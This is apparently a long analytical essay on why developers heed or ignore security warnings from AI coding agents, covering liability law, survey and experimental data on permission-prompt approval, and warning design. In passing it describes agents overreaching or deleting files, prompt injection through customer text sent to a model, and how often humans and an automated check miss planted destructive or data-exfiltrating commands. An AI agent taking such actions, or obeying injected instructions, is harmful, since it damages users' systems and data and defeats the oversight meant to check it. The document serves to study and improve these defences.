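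Counting the 17 minutes a developer spends reading a change as work done is much cheaper. If the firm would otherwise bear the whole loss, it gains 43 minutes each time a developer reads one. But if the firm rewards the number of reviews, developers may approve more changes without reading them, since an unread approval takes seconds and counts as much as one that follows a reading. Requiring written comments makes reviews harder to fake, though an agent can write the comments too.

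A firm may also bear only part of the loss from a breach. If its customers bear 80% of the loss and cannot claim it back, reading the warning saves the firm 12 minutes but takes 17. A firm that considers only its own interests then has no reason to have its staff read the warning, however well it manages them.

### An open-source maintainer

Suppose a volunteer maintains a library that 10,000 projects use, and a flaw would take up one hour of each project's time and 10 hours of the maintainer's. A 30-minute review that catches half of such flaws saves time overall if more than about one change in 10,000 contains a flaw. It saves the maintainer time only if more than one change in 10 does. Maintainers who review changes when flaws are rarer than that are giving up their own time to help their users.

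Maintainers also lose time when contributors ignore the advice to review generated code. If a contributor submits 300 lines from an agent without reading them, the contributor saves time, but the maintainer, who never used the agent, has to read the lines or reject the change unread. At 10 minutes per 35 lines, the reading takes about 86 minutes.

### A product that handles customers' data

When a developer builds a model into a support chatbot, the developer decides how much protection to build, but customers bear much of the loss from a leak. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detecting prompt injections, describes how such products typically work. The developer writes an instruction, such as a request to summarise a text. The program adds the customer's text to the end, sometimes after special characters, and sends both to the model. This makes prompt injection possible.

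Developers can easily find warnings about prompt injection. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), OWASP ranked it first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. Microsoft's security response team calls the indirect form, hidden in material that the model processes, one of the most common techniques in real incidents. The team recommends isolating untrusted text, using fixed rules to block outgoing connections, and combining several defences, all of which takes engineering work. Telling the model to ignore any instructions from customers takes seconds, but the same paper cites a benchmark in which agents running on older models, such as GPT-4, remained vulnerable even under strong prompting.

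No study appears to have measured how well the developers of such products understand prompt injection. The closest evidence concerns ordinary vulnerabilities. Morkonda and colleagues cite research showing that most developers have no security experience and generally have trouble spotting security problems. They add that to get secure code from a model, a developer may have to ask for the exact precaution, such as hashing passwords with a salt (storing them in a scrambled form that includes random characters). Someone without security experience may not know to ask. The paper also describes it as paradoxical to expect that people who use models to save time will spend that time checking the results.

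Prompt injection is a newer problem than stored passwords, so developers probably understand it no better. A developer who has never heard of it treats p as zero, and one who relies on a sentence in the instructions to prevent it overestimates how well that works. Neither is rejecting advice because it takes too much effort, as Herley's users did. Making them pay for leaks would help only if it led them, or their employers, to learn about the threat.

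### Contracts and insurance

Between companies, the contract usually decides who pays. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent. Vendors of business software commonly limit their liability in a similar way, and an employer that accepts such terms for a coding agent pays for most of the damage itself. This gives the employer a reason to supervise the agent but gives the vendor less reason to make it safer.

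Insurance spreads a loss over everyone who pays premiums. It therefore lowers s for the firm that buys it, which weakens the firm's incentive to check anything. An insurer can restore that incentive by charging less to firms that isolate their agents or review changes to login code.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to check their insurance against Europe's new liability rules and to state clearly in their contracts who is responsible for security updates. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release about insurance brokers, warns that the new German law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover, and so with more at stake than they realize.

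### Europe's new liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without showing that the maker was careless. They still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if the case is too technical for them to prove. They don't have to explain how an AI system works.

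Countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Reed Smith points out that a correction to the text makes them apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished writing the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had draft laws. The German parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. In Austria, Januschewsky found that the government had still not sent parliament a bill as of 4 December. An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so people in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for the new rules to apply.

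The directive covers death and injury, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Suppose an app with a flaw in its generated code deletes a customer's family photos. The company that sells the app has to compensate the customer, unless the customer can restore the photos from a backup at no cost. If a prompt injection makes the company's chatbot reveal customer records, the directive doesn't apply, because it excludes privacy breaches, but customers can still claim under data protection law. The directive also excludes purely financial losses and the loss of data used for work, so a professional developer whose agent erases their work files can't use it to claim compensation from the agent's vendor.

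For the losses it does cover, the directive considerably increases the seller's liability. The seller remains liable even if an attacker exploited the flaw, and is also liable for harm caused by a failure to supply necessary security updates. A contract can't remove the seller's liability to an injured person. A larger manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product may agree not to recover the money from that company, but the injured person can still claim against either of them.

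A seller can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the seller knew. A company that had never heard of prompt injection could therefore hardly use this defence, because OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the security risks for language model applications.

All this applies to the business that supplies the product, so an employee's s does not change. The business has to pass the incentive on to its employees, for instance by giving them time for reviews.

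### Europe's new reporting duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, including software. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

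The reporting duty doesn't compensate anyone, but it makes it harder for a firm to keep quiet and leave its customers with the loss. According to *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty also covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. But manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, so for now a firm that never investigates its alerts may have less to report.

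The act should also strengthen compensation claims once its main duties apply, because under the liability directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

Both laws largely spare people who give their software away.

| Who | Liability directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who publishes free software and makes no money from it | Not liable | No duties |
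| Contributor to somebody else's free project | Not liable | No duties |
| Foundation that supports a project over time | Usually not liable | Light duties, no administrative fines |
| Company that sells free software | Liable | Full duties of a manufacturer |
| Company that builds a free library into its product | Liable for the library's defects too | Full duties for the product |

The foundations in the third row, which the European Commission calls "open-source software stewards", must adopt a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Taking donations doesn't make a project commercial if its maintainers don't intend to make a profit, according to GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024). But a maintainer who tries to profit from selling the software or support for it may have to meet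 a manufacturer's duties, as OpenSSF's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Brief Guide for Open Source Software (OSS) Developers* explains.

The maintainer of the library that 10,000 projects use therefore still has an s close to zero, but a company that sells a product containing the library now has a stronger reason to check it or pay the maintainer to do so. This division seems sensible because the company earns money from the library and can spread the cost over its customers. It fails if every company that uses the library waits for another to pay.

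### How liability can add warnings

Liability can also backfire, because a vendor that fears a claim may respond by adding another warning. A notice that takes three seconds to dismiss and appears in a million sessions a day would take up about 833 hours of users' time daily, without the vendor paying for any of it. Vendors have a reason to issue too many warnings because they may bear some of the loss when a warning is ignored but none of the effort of heeding it. Employees have a reason to heed too few, since they must do the reviewing and bear little of the loss if they skip it.

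A notice written for this purpose is often too general to help. Anthropic's statement that auto mode does not guarantee safety is accurate, but it increases c and barely changes d. Readers can't tell whether a vendor wrote such a notice to inform them or to protect itself, and vendors often want to do both.

The directive makes this tactic less effective. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". But warnings can still help a vendor, because courts have to consider a product's instructions and presentation when they decide whether it is defective, and they can reduce compensation if the injured person was negligent. A vendor could argue that a user who ignored a clear warning was negligent. The vendor can also still rely on its contract and notices for losses outside the directive, which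 include most of what a professional developer could lose.

The directive also requires courts to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse, such as mistakes a machine's user makes through lack of concentration. If courts apply the same reasoning to coding agents, a vendor may not be able to blame users who predictably approve the sixtieth prompt of the day without reading it. The vendor would then have a reason to show fewer prompts and to limit the damage the agent can do.

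## What developers do with warnings, and whether it is choice or fatigue

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. They also start a quarter of their interactive sessions in bypass mode, where hardly any prompts appear. Approving so readily may be a sensible choice, since most prompts are harmless, or users may have stopped taking in what they approve. Developers who have weighed the risk will still notice a dangerous command instead of approving it out of habit with the rest.

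### Approvals, rules and bypass mode

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code offers for a whole task, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they do read some of what the agent shows them. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, and a developer may reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

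Users now approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Over the same months, more users wrote rules that approve routine commands in advance. The remaining prompts should have been riskier on average, and users should have refused more of them. Newer models may be proposing fewer bad commands, or users may be reading the prompts less, and the two approval rates aren't enough to tell which.

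By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules are broader than they look. Anthropic counted 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. In practice, allowing an interpreter permits almost as much as allowing any command. Some developers surely know this and accept it. But a rule for Python looks like permission to run the project's own scripts, when it also lets the agent run code that deletes the project.

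Developers describe themselves as fairly careful. Researchers interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* in the summer of 2026, then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Yet 70.1% of the same group said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading requests carefully.

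Li and colleagues screened 16 agent users for an experiment. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button to make prompts go away. In the ordinary interface the study used for comparison, that button gives a tool unrestricted permission from then on. Sixteen people recruited from university mailing lists and LinkedIn are too few for a reliable percentage, but their answers show that people may grant standing permission more out of impatience than trust.

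In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore seem little or no more careful about what an agent does on their machine.

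### Evidence that developers choose

Several findings are consistent with developers choosing which requests to check closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that 76.6% of survey respondents said they check a request more closely if it would write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. When the agent runs in a controlled environment, 82.2% said they are more willing to grant permission. People would behave this way if they followed the rule for a single warning (heed it if c < p × d × H × s), since isolating the agent lowers H, the possible loss.

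About three in ten also said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, although their employer bears most of the loss there. Developers may care about harm to others, or about their own jobs, as well as direct damage to themselves.

Experienced users supervise coding agents differently from new users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some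 of the difference may arise because people who never trusted the tool stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

Bypass mode looks even more like a choice, since a user has to switch it on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They are weighing the risk against the interruptions, and they could be right to accept it for a project with little to lose.

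Other results are harder to explain as deliberate choice. In Wu and colleagues' study, 65 respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They approved actions without close review more often than the other respondents did for six of the seven types of action, although they would be the most careful group if scrutiny rose with the stakes. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards in any of the 110 combinations of task and safeguard tested. This is evidence against the idea that developers read fewer prompts because they rely on other protections, such as restricting what the agent can reach.

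Developers who choose to ignore warnings may misjudge where the danger lies. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely, and 36% did the same for requests to access the internet or connected services. An agent that steals a secret usually has to send it somewhere, so internet access deserves about as much suspicion as access to secrets.

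People approving a coding agent's commands may look more for obvious destruction than for other threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused such commands against the clock. They wrongly approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, compared with 35% of commands that read login credentials and 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code.

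The command that players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs a script stored in the project, and the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Meanwhile, 45% blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command that deletes old build files but contains the notorious `rm -rf`. People seem to watch for commands that look destructive, but a command can steal data without looking destructive.

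### What researchers mean by fatigue

Three ideas from research on security behaviour bear on the other explanation, and only two of them describe people who have stopped deciding.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security rules. Employees weighed the trouble a rule caused them against the benefit to themselves and the company. Most would accept some inconvenience for the company's sake, but the inconvenience of all the rules added up, and past a certain point they put their own work first. The researchers called this limited willingness the compliance budget and concluded that a company should manage it as carefully as its money.

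Reading a prompt about deleting a folder takes from the same limited attention a developer uses to read dozens of prompts about running tests. A developer who runs out of attention and stops reading is still making a choice, perhaps a reasonable one, but that choice depends on the other demands their employer and tools have already placed on them that day.

Security fatigue is less deliberate. Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues, working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), interviewed 40 ordinary computer users for *Security Fatigue* (2016). They had not planned to ask about fatigue, but it came up in more than half of the interviews. People felt resigned, put off decisions or took the easiest option. One said of security warnings, "I don't pay any attention to those things anymore." The study did not measure whether people with fatigue came to more harm.

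Habituation requires no decision or feeling. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues repeated the scans over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week and recovered only partly between days. They then tracked people's phone app installations for three weeks, during which the share of permission warnings people heeded fell substantially.

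The brain scans are weaker evidence of carelessness than they may seem, because people need less effort to recognise a familiar picture whether or not they act on it. The phone experiment measured what people did, but some may have heeded fewer warnings because they had learned that nothing bad followed.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of developers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, though people who have stopped noticing prompts are unlikely to report it fully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster. The first interviewee sounds habituated, while the second seems to be weighing the time that prompts take, but both may approve the same prompts.

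### A test with planted commands

Developers who ignore warnings by choice, to save attention for serious risks, should refuse a clearly dangerous command even late in the day, while habituated developers should miss it more often as they see more prompts. Anthropic published a test of these predictions in the article that announced auto mode as Claude Code's default.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

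The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that replaces prompts in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not depend on session length.

The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that the check allowed. So the check and the testers both stopped 137 commands, and both missed 110. Having a person also review everything the check allowed would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming that person was no better at catching them than these testers.

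With a sample of 1,053, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The design raises bigger doubts, because the files belonged to the study and testers risked little or nothing of their own by approving the command. In the rule's terms, H × s was close to zero for them, so clicking through was sensible if they wanted to finish. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was watching them work, which tends to make people more careful.

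The planted commands may also have been easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, whereas a real attack can hide behind a familiar script name. Each tester met one in a single session, while a developer may go months without seeing a harmful prompt, and people get worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Players of the browser game, who expected threats and saw them in about a third of the commands, caught two-thirds of the threats.

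The fall from 17% to 5% is the best evidence for habituation, because the danger was the same and only the number of earlier prompts differed. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 may have included more of them from the start. Anthropic has not published how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Fifty harmless prompts are also some evidence that the next one will be harmless, so testers had some reason to relax, but not enough to approve an obviously destructive command on a machine that mattered.

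Anthropic also had reasons to hope for a low human score, because it published the figures while justifying a change to its own product and it benefits if users let Claude work for longer without stopping. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for this year, nonetheless accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He also points out that the automated check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

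Similarly, *Let the Agent Do It?* found that 113 people supervising an agent through a simulated day explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The 13.6% figure is a weak estimate for working developers, but it would have to be far off for the average approval click to be a dependable safeguard.

### Reviewers of real projects

Code review helps test the objection that nothing was at stake, because reviewers of public projects have to live with what they merge. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers relax over time. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents and who together had submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months.

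These reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviews also came later, with the median time after the pull request opened rising from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's record to 13.5 hours in the later half. The changes had not become smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell while approval of agents' changes rose, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

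Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. They argue that people who had learned to trust agents for good reasons would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely, whereas the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment mainly on things that need changing. A reviewer who receives better code will approve more and comment less without reading any less.

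The agents may well have been producing better code, since all of them received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

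About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Even at the end, reviewers approved well under half of the agents' changes, compared with the 97% approval rate for permission prompts. A pull request is a set of changed lines that a reviewer can come back to, while a prompt holds up work the developer wants finished. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the changed lines in an agent's code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without reading them.

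### Developers who know about incidents

Wu and colleagues found that developers who had heard of the dangers were less careful with prompts than those who had not, so ignorance of the dangers doesn't seem to explain why developers ignore prompts. Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none.

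Heavier use may explain much of the gap, because people who work with agents all day hear more stories of incidents and answer more prompts. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long each person had used agents, the odds of approving without close review were still 2.8 times as high for those who knew of incidents. But neither measure counts the prompts a person has seen, which is what matters for habituation. Someone who runs one agent for an hour every day and someone who runs five agents all day are both daily users.

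Learned confidence could also explain some of this behavior. A developer who reads about a deleted database, then sees a thousand prompts pass without trouble, may conclude that it won't happen to them. A thousand harmless prompts are far too few to support that conclusion.

Causation may also run the other way, because people who approve things unread are more likely to have an incident to report. Those who follow security news may also be more honest about their habits, or at least more aware of them.

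The smaller group had only 46 people, so the true gap could be small. The adjusted odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.8 times as high. Reactions also vary, and one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Still, the survey does not support the idea that telling developers about more incidents will make them read more prompts. Developers who were more worried about the risks also did not report using more safeguards.

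### Security that nobody asked for

Developers sometimes neglect security without deciding to and without having seen too many warnings. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a realistic coding task with an AI assistant. The tasks, such as building the part of a website that lets users change their profile, did not mention security.

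At least 12 of the 14 participants did not mention security in their first request to the assistant, although they had all just been discussing it and some had named the relevant weaknesses. Only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw at once that the generated code trusted whatever user ID a visitor sent, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained and learned of a type of attack he had not considered.

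Nobody in these sessions had clicked through 50 prompts, so habituation cannot explain the result. The engineers described the feature they wanted and judged the output by whether it worked, and most don't seem to have weighed security and decided against it. One said that with AI tools, security considerations "take a backseat in my head". Years of experience did not predict who would notice a problem, though with so few people only a very strong pattern would have been visible.

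As with the planted commands, the engineers had nothing at stake. One was satisfied with his result in the study but said it would not have satisfied him at work. The study also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer model might have added the missing check without being asked. Still, the study suggests that security advice can fail even with people who know and accept it, because nothing reminds them of it when they type the request.

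### How much reading a prompt catches

The planted commands give the first large measurement for permission prompts of d, the chance that paying attention catches the harm. Earlier examples assumed that a five-second check catches half of all harmful actions. The table shows the break-even probability for other values of d, assuming a five-second check and a 10-hour loss that falls entirely on the developer.

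| Who is reading | Share of harmful commands caught (d) | Worth checking if more than this share of prompts is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1 in 360 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 1 in 980 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 1 in 1,220 |
| Assumed in earlier examples | 50% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Players of the browser game | 66% | 1 in 4,800 |

The testers' 13.6% catch rate may understate how much prompts help people who read them, because it averages testers who read the command with testers who only clicked. If those who read it did as well as the game's players, who caught about 66%, then only about one tester in five read it (20% × 66% ≈ 13%), and only about one in 13 after 50 prompts. This estimate is rough because the commands were different and some players scored well by refusing nearly everything.

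An employer that wants to know how well prompts protect its systems should use the low figure, since it describes what people do. A developer deciding whether to read the next prompt should use the high figure, because it measures what reading would catch. A developer who used the average instead would be choosing not to read because other people don't.

Developers easily make this mistake when they judge from their own experience. Suppose someone answers 100 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, so a harmful one comes up about every 100 working days. If they read every prompt and catch 66% of the harmful ones, they stop one about every 150 working days. If they click through and catch 5%, they stop one every 2,000 working days, or more than eight years. They will have seen prompts that never stopped anything, just as Herley's users saw certificate errors that never did. When an agent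 does delete something, they may remember approving the command and take that as more proof that prompts don't work.

This developer leaves the prompts unread because they seem useless, which makes them useless. The developer's record doesn't show what reading would have caught. That doesn't mean the developer should start reading everything. At five seconds per prompt, a careful reader spends about 21 hours for every harmful action stopped, which is worthwhile only if such actions do more than 21 hours' worth of damage on average. But if a click takes one second, a developer who doesn't read spends about 56 hours for each harmful action stopped, not counting the interruptions. Developers can read prompts, switch them off, or approve them unread. Approving them unread seems to be the most common choice, and it keeps most of the interruption while giving up most of the protection.

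## How security warnings for developers should be designed

Better design could make more warnings worth reading. A single warning is worth heeding if c < p × d × H × s. Fewer false alarms raise p, the share of warnings that concern real harm. A prompt that is quicker to understand lowers c, the effort it takes, and one that makes the harm visible raises d, the chance that a reader catches it. Wording hardly changes H, the size of the loss, or s, the developer's share of it, because these depend mostly on what the agent can reach and who bears the loss.

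### False alarms

Browser makers have long tested warnings, and the early laboratory results were discouraging. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) tested certificate warnings on 100 people who were looking up information on websites. On a bank's site, 90% of Firefox 2 users and 90% of Internet Explorer 7 users clicked through the warning, compared with 55% of those who saw Firefox 3's new full-page warning. But when another team ran a similar experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

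*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided this problem by measuring how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million real warnings.

| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings. Some laboratory studies have found rates that high, but rates in the field are much lower.

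Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list with almost no false alarms, while a certificate error usually means a badly configured website. People ignored certificate warnings most, as the rule predicts. The warnings also looked different, so false alarms may not fully explain why people ignored some more than others.

Repetition probably contributed to Chrome's 70.2% clickthrough rate. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site when warned but visits another nine times despite the warnings. That person clicks through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although they behave the same way in both. Chrome users also clicked through the most common certificate error most often (81.8%) and fastest, with about half of those clicks coming within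 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, the rate was 57.4% and half the clicks came within 2.7 seconds.

Designers can remove some false alarms by finding out what causes them. The slides for Felt's *Improving SSL warnings* (SSL is the encryption that certificates support) list causes such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, anti-virus software and the login pages of public networks. A browser that detects a wrong clock could ask the user to correct it, which would be more useful than warning about attackers.

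In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) count an alert from a code scanner as a false alarm whenever the developer who sees it takes no action, even if the scanner was right. This definition is stricter than most, but it makes sense because an alert that nobody acts on uses up attention and prevents nothing.

### Interrupting only for serious risks

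Suppose an agent shows a developer 100 prompts a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. If checking a prompt takes five seconds and a harmful action causes a 10-hour loss, checking every prompt isn't worth the developer's time. If the agent can instead rank actions by risk and show only the riskiest two a day, and these include 90% of the harmful ones, then one prompt in 222 is harmful and reading the prompts is clearly worthwhile. The other 10% of harmful actions run without a prompt, but a developer who had stopped reading would have missed most of them anyway.

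According to Wang and colleagues, in April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during tasks, and none adjusted its prompts to the risk of the action. Claude Code's auto mode now comes close to doing so, though it decides on most actions without asking the developer.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts, and one weakened protection more than the other. Participants who set their own rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who answered every prompt. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach still came to them for approval, and they approved it. When a model reduced the prompts to ten, participants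 blocked only about six points less than those who answered all 18. None of the participants had a professional software background, so developers might do better or worse.

### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand, or that would at least steer confused users to safety. They simplified the text from a US eleventh-grade reading level to a sixth-grade one, according to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, but this barely improved understanding.

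*Improving SSL Warnings* got more users to heed a browser warning through "opinionated design", which uses colour and layout to promote the safe choice and make the unsafe one less prominent. Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* reports that 30.9% of users heeded the existing warning, 32.1% heeded an unsuccessful redesign, and 58.3% heeded the final design. After Chrome adopted the final design, the share in everyday use rose from 37% to 62%. The "nearly 30%" in the paper's abstract is therefore a gain in percentage points, and the share of users who heeded the warning almost doubled.

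It is less clear whether the extra users benefited. If Herley was right that almost all certificate warnings are false alarms, most of these users turned away from a safe site. Akhawe and Felt mention the argument that warnings should discourage them anyway, because lost visitors give site owners a reason to fix their certificates. No such argument applies to a developer who refuses a harmless command.

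Opinionated design, which highlights the safe choice, suits warnings that are usually right or that are little trouble to obey. Most permission prompts are neither. Suppose a highlighted "Refuse" button raised refusals from 3% to 6% of prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 were harmful. Over 10,000 prompts, the developer would refuse about 300 more harmless actions. If each took a minute to put right, that would take five hours. A coding agent should therefore highlight the safe choice only where it has specific evidence of harm.

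Other visual and verbal changes also affect behaviour. In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues tested messages inviting Facebook users to turn on two-factor login, with an average of 622,419 people per experiment. Clicks on the button rose by over 30% when the message stressed the user's own responsibility, by nearly 30% when it explained how the protection works, and by 26.5% when it included the user's name. These relative gains in clicks don't show how many attacks the messages prevented, or whether the protection was worth people's time, which Redmiles and colleagues tried to calculate.

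The result about responsibility has a drawback when applied to developers' tools. If a vendor tells users they are responsible for what an agent does, they may read more carefully, but the vendor may also be preparing to blame them. Golla and colleagues add that they don't regard users as solely, or even primarily, responsible for their own security. The result about explanations is easier to apply, because a developer who knows how a protection works can judge when it applies.

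### Making a warning quicker to act on

The second click that designers often add to make people think again doesn't seem to work. Chrome users needed two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox users needed one, yet a larger share of Chrome users went through. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. An "Are you sure?" box on a permission prompt would therefore probably add effort and catch few mistakes.

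A warning should show the important facts in its main text, because few users click for more detail. Users clicked "Help me understand" in 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details". Chrome put the type of error in the main text, and users responded differently to different errors. Firefox showed it only in a later box, where users confirmed at much the same rate whatever the error was. If a command will delete something, that fact should appear at the top of the prompt.

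The timing of a warning can matter more than its wording. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers ignored nearly all the alerts they were sent from a nightly scan of the company's code. When the same scanner commented on changes they had just submitted for review, they fixed most of what it found. The scanner was no more accurate than before, but the developers still had the code in mind, so the alerts took much less effort to deal with.

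Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, added warnings to an encryption library. Developers who chose a weak method saw a warning as they worked, which suggested a safer replacement where possible, and most of them fixed their code. A coding agent can also offer to make the safer change itself.

### Showing what a command will do

As with `python3 setup.py`, the text of a command may not show what makes it dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows the steps written in a project file called the Makefile. Those steps delete only the `build` folder in one project, but delete the source code and the project's history in another. A prompt that shows only the command looks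 the same in both.

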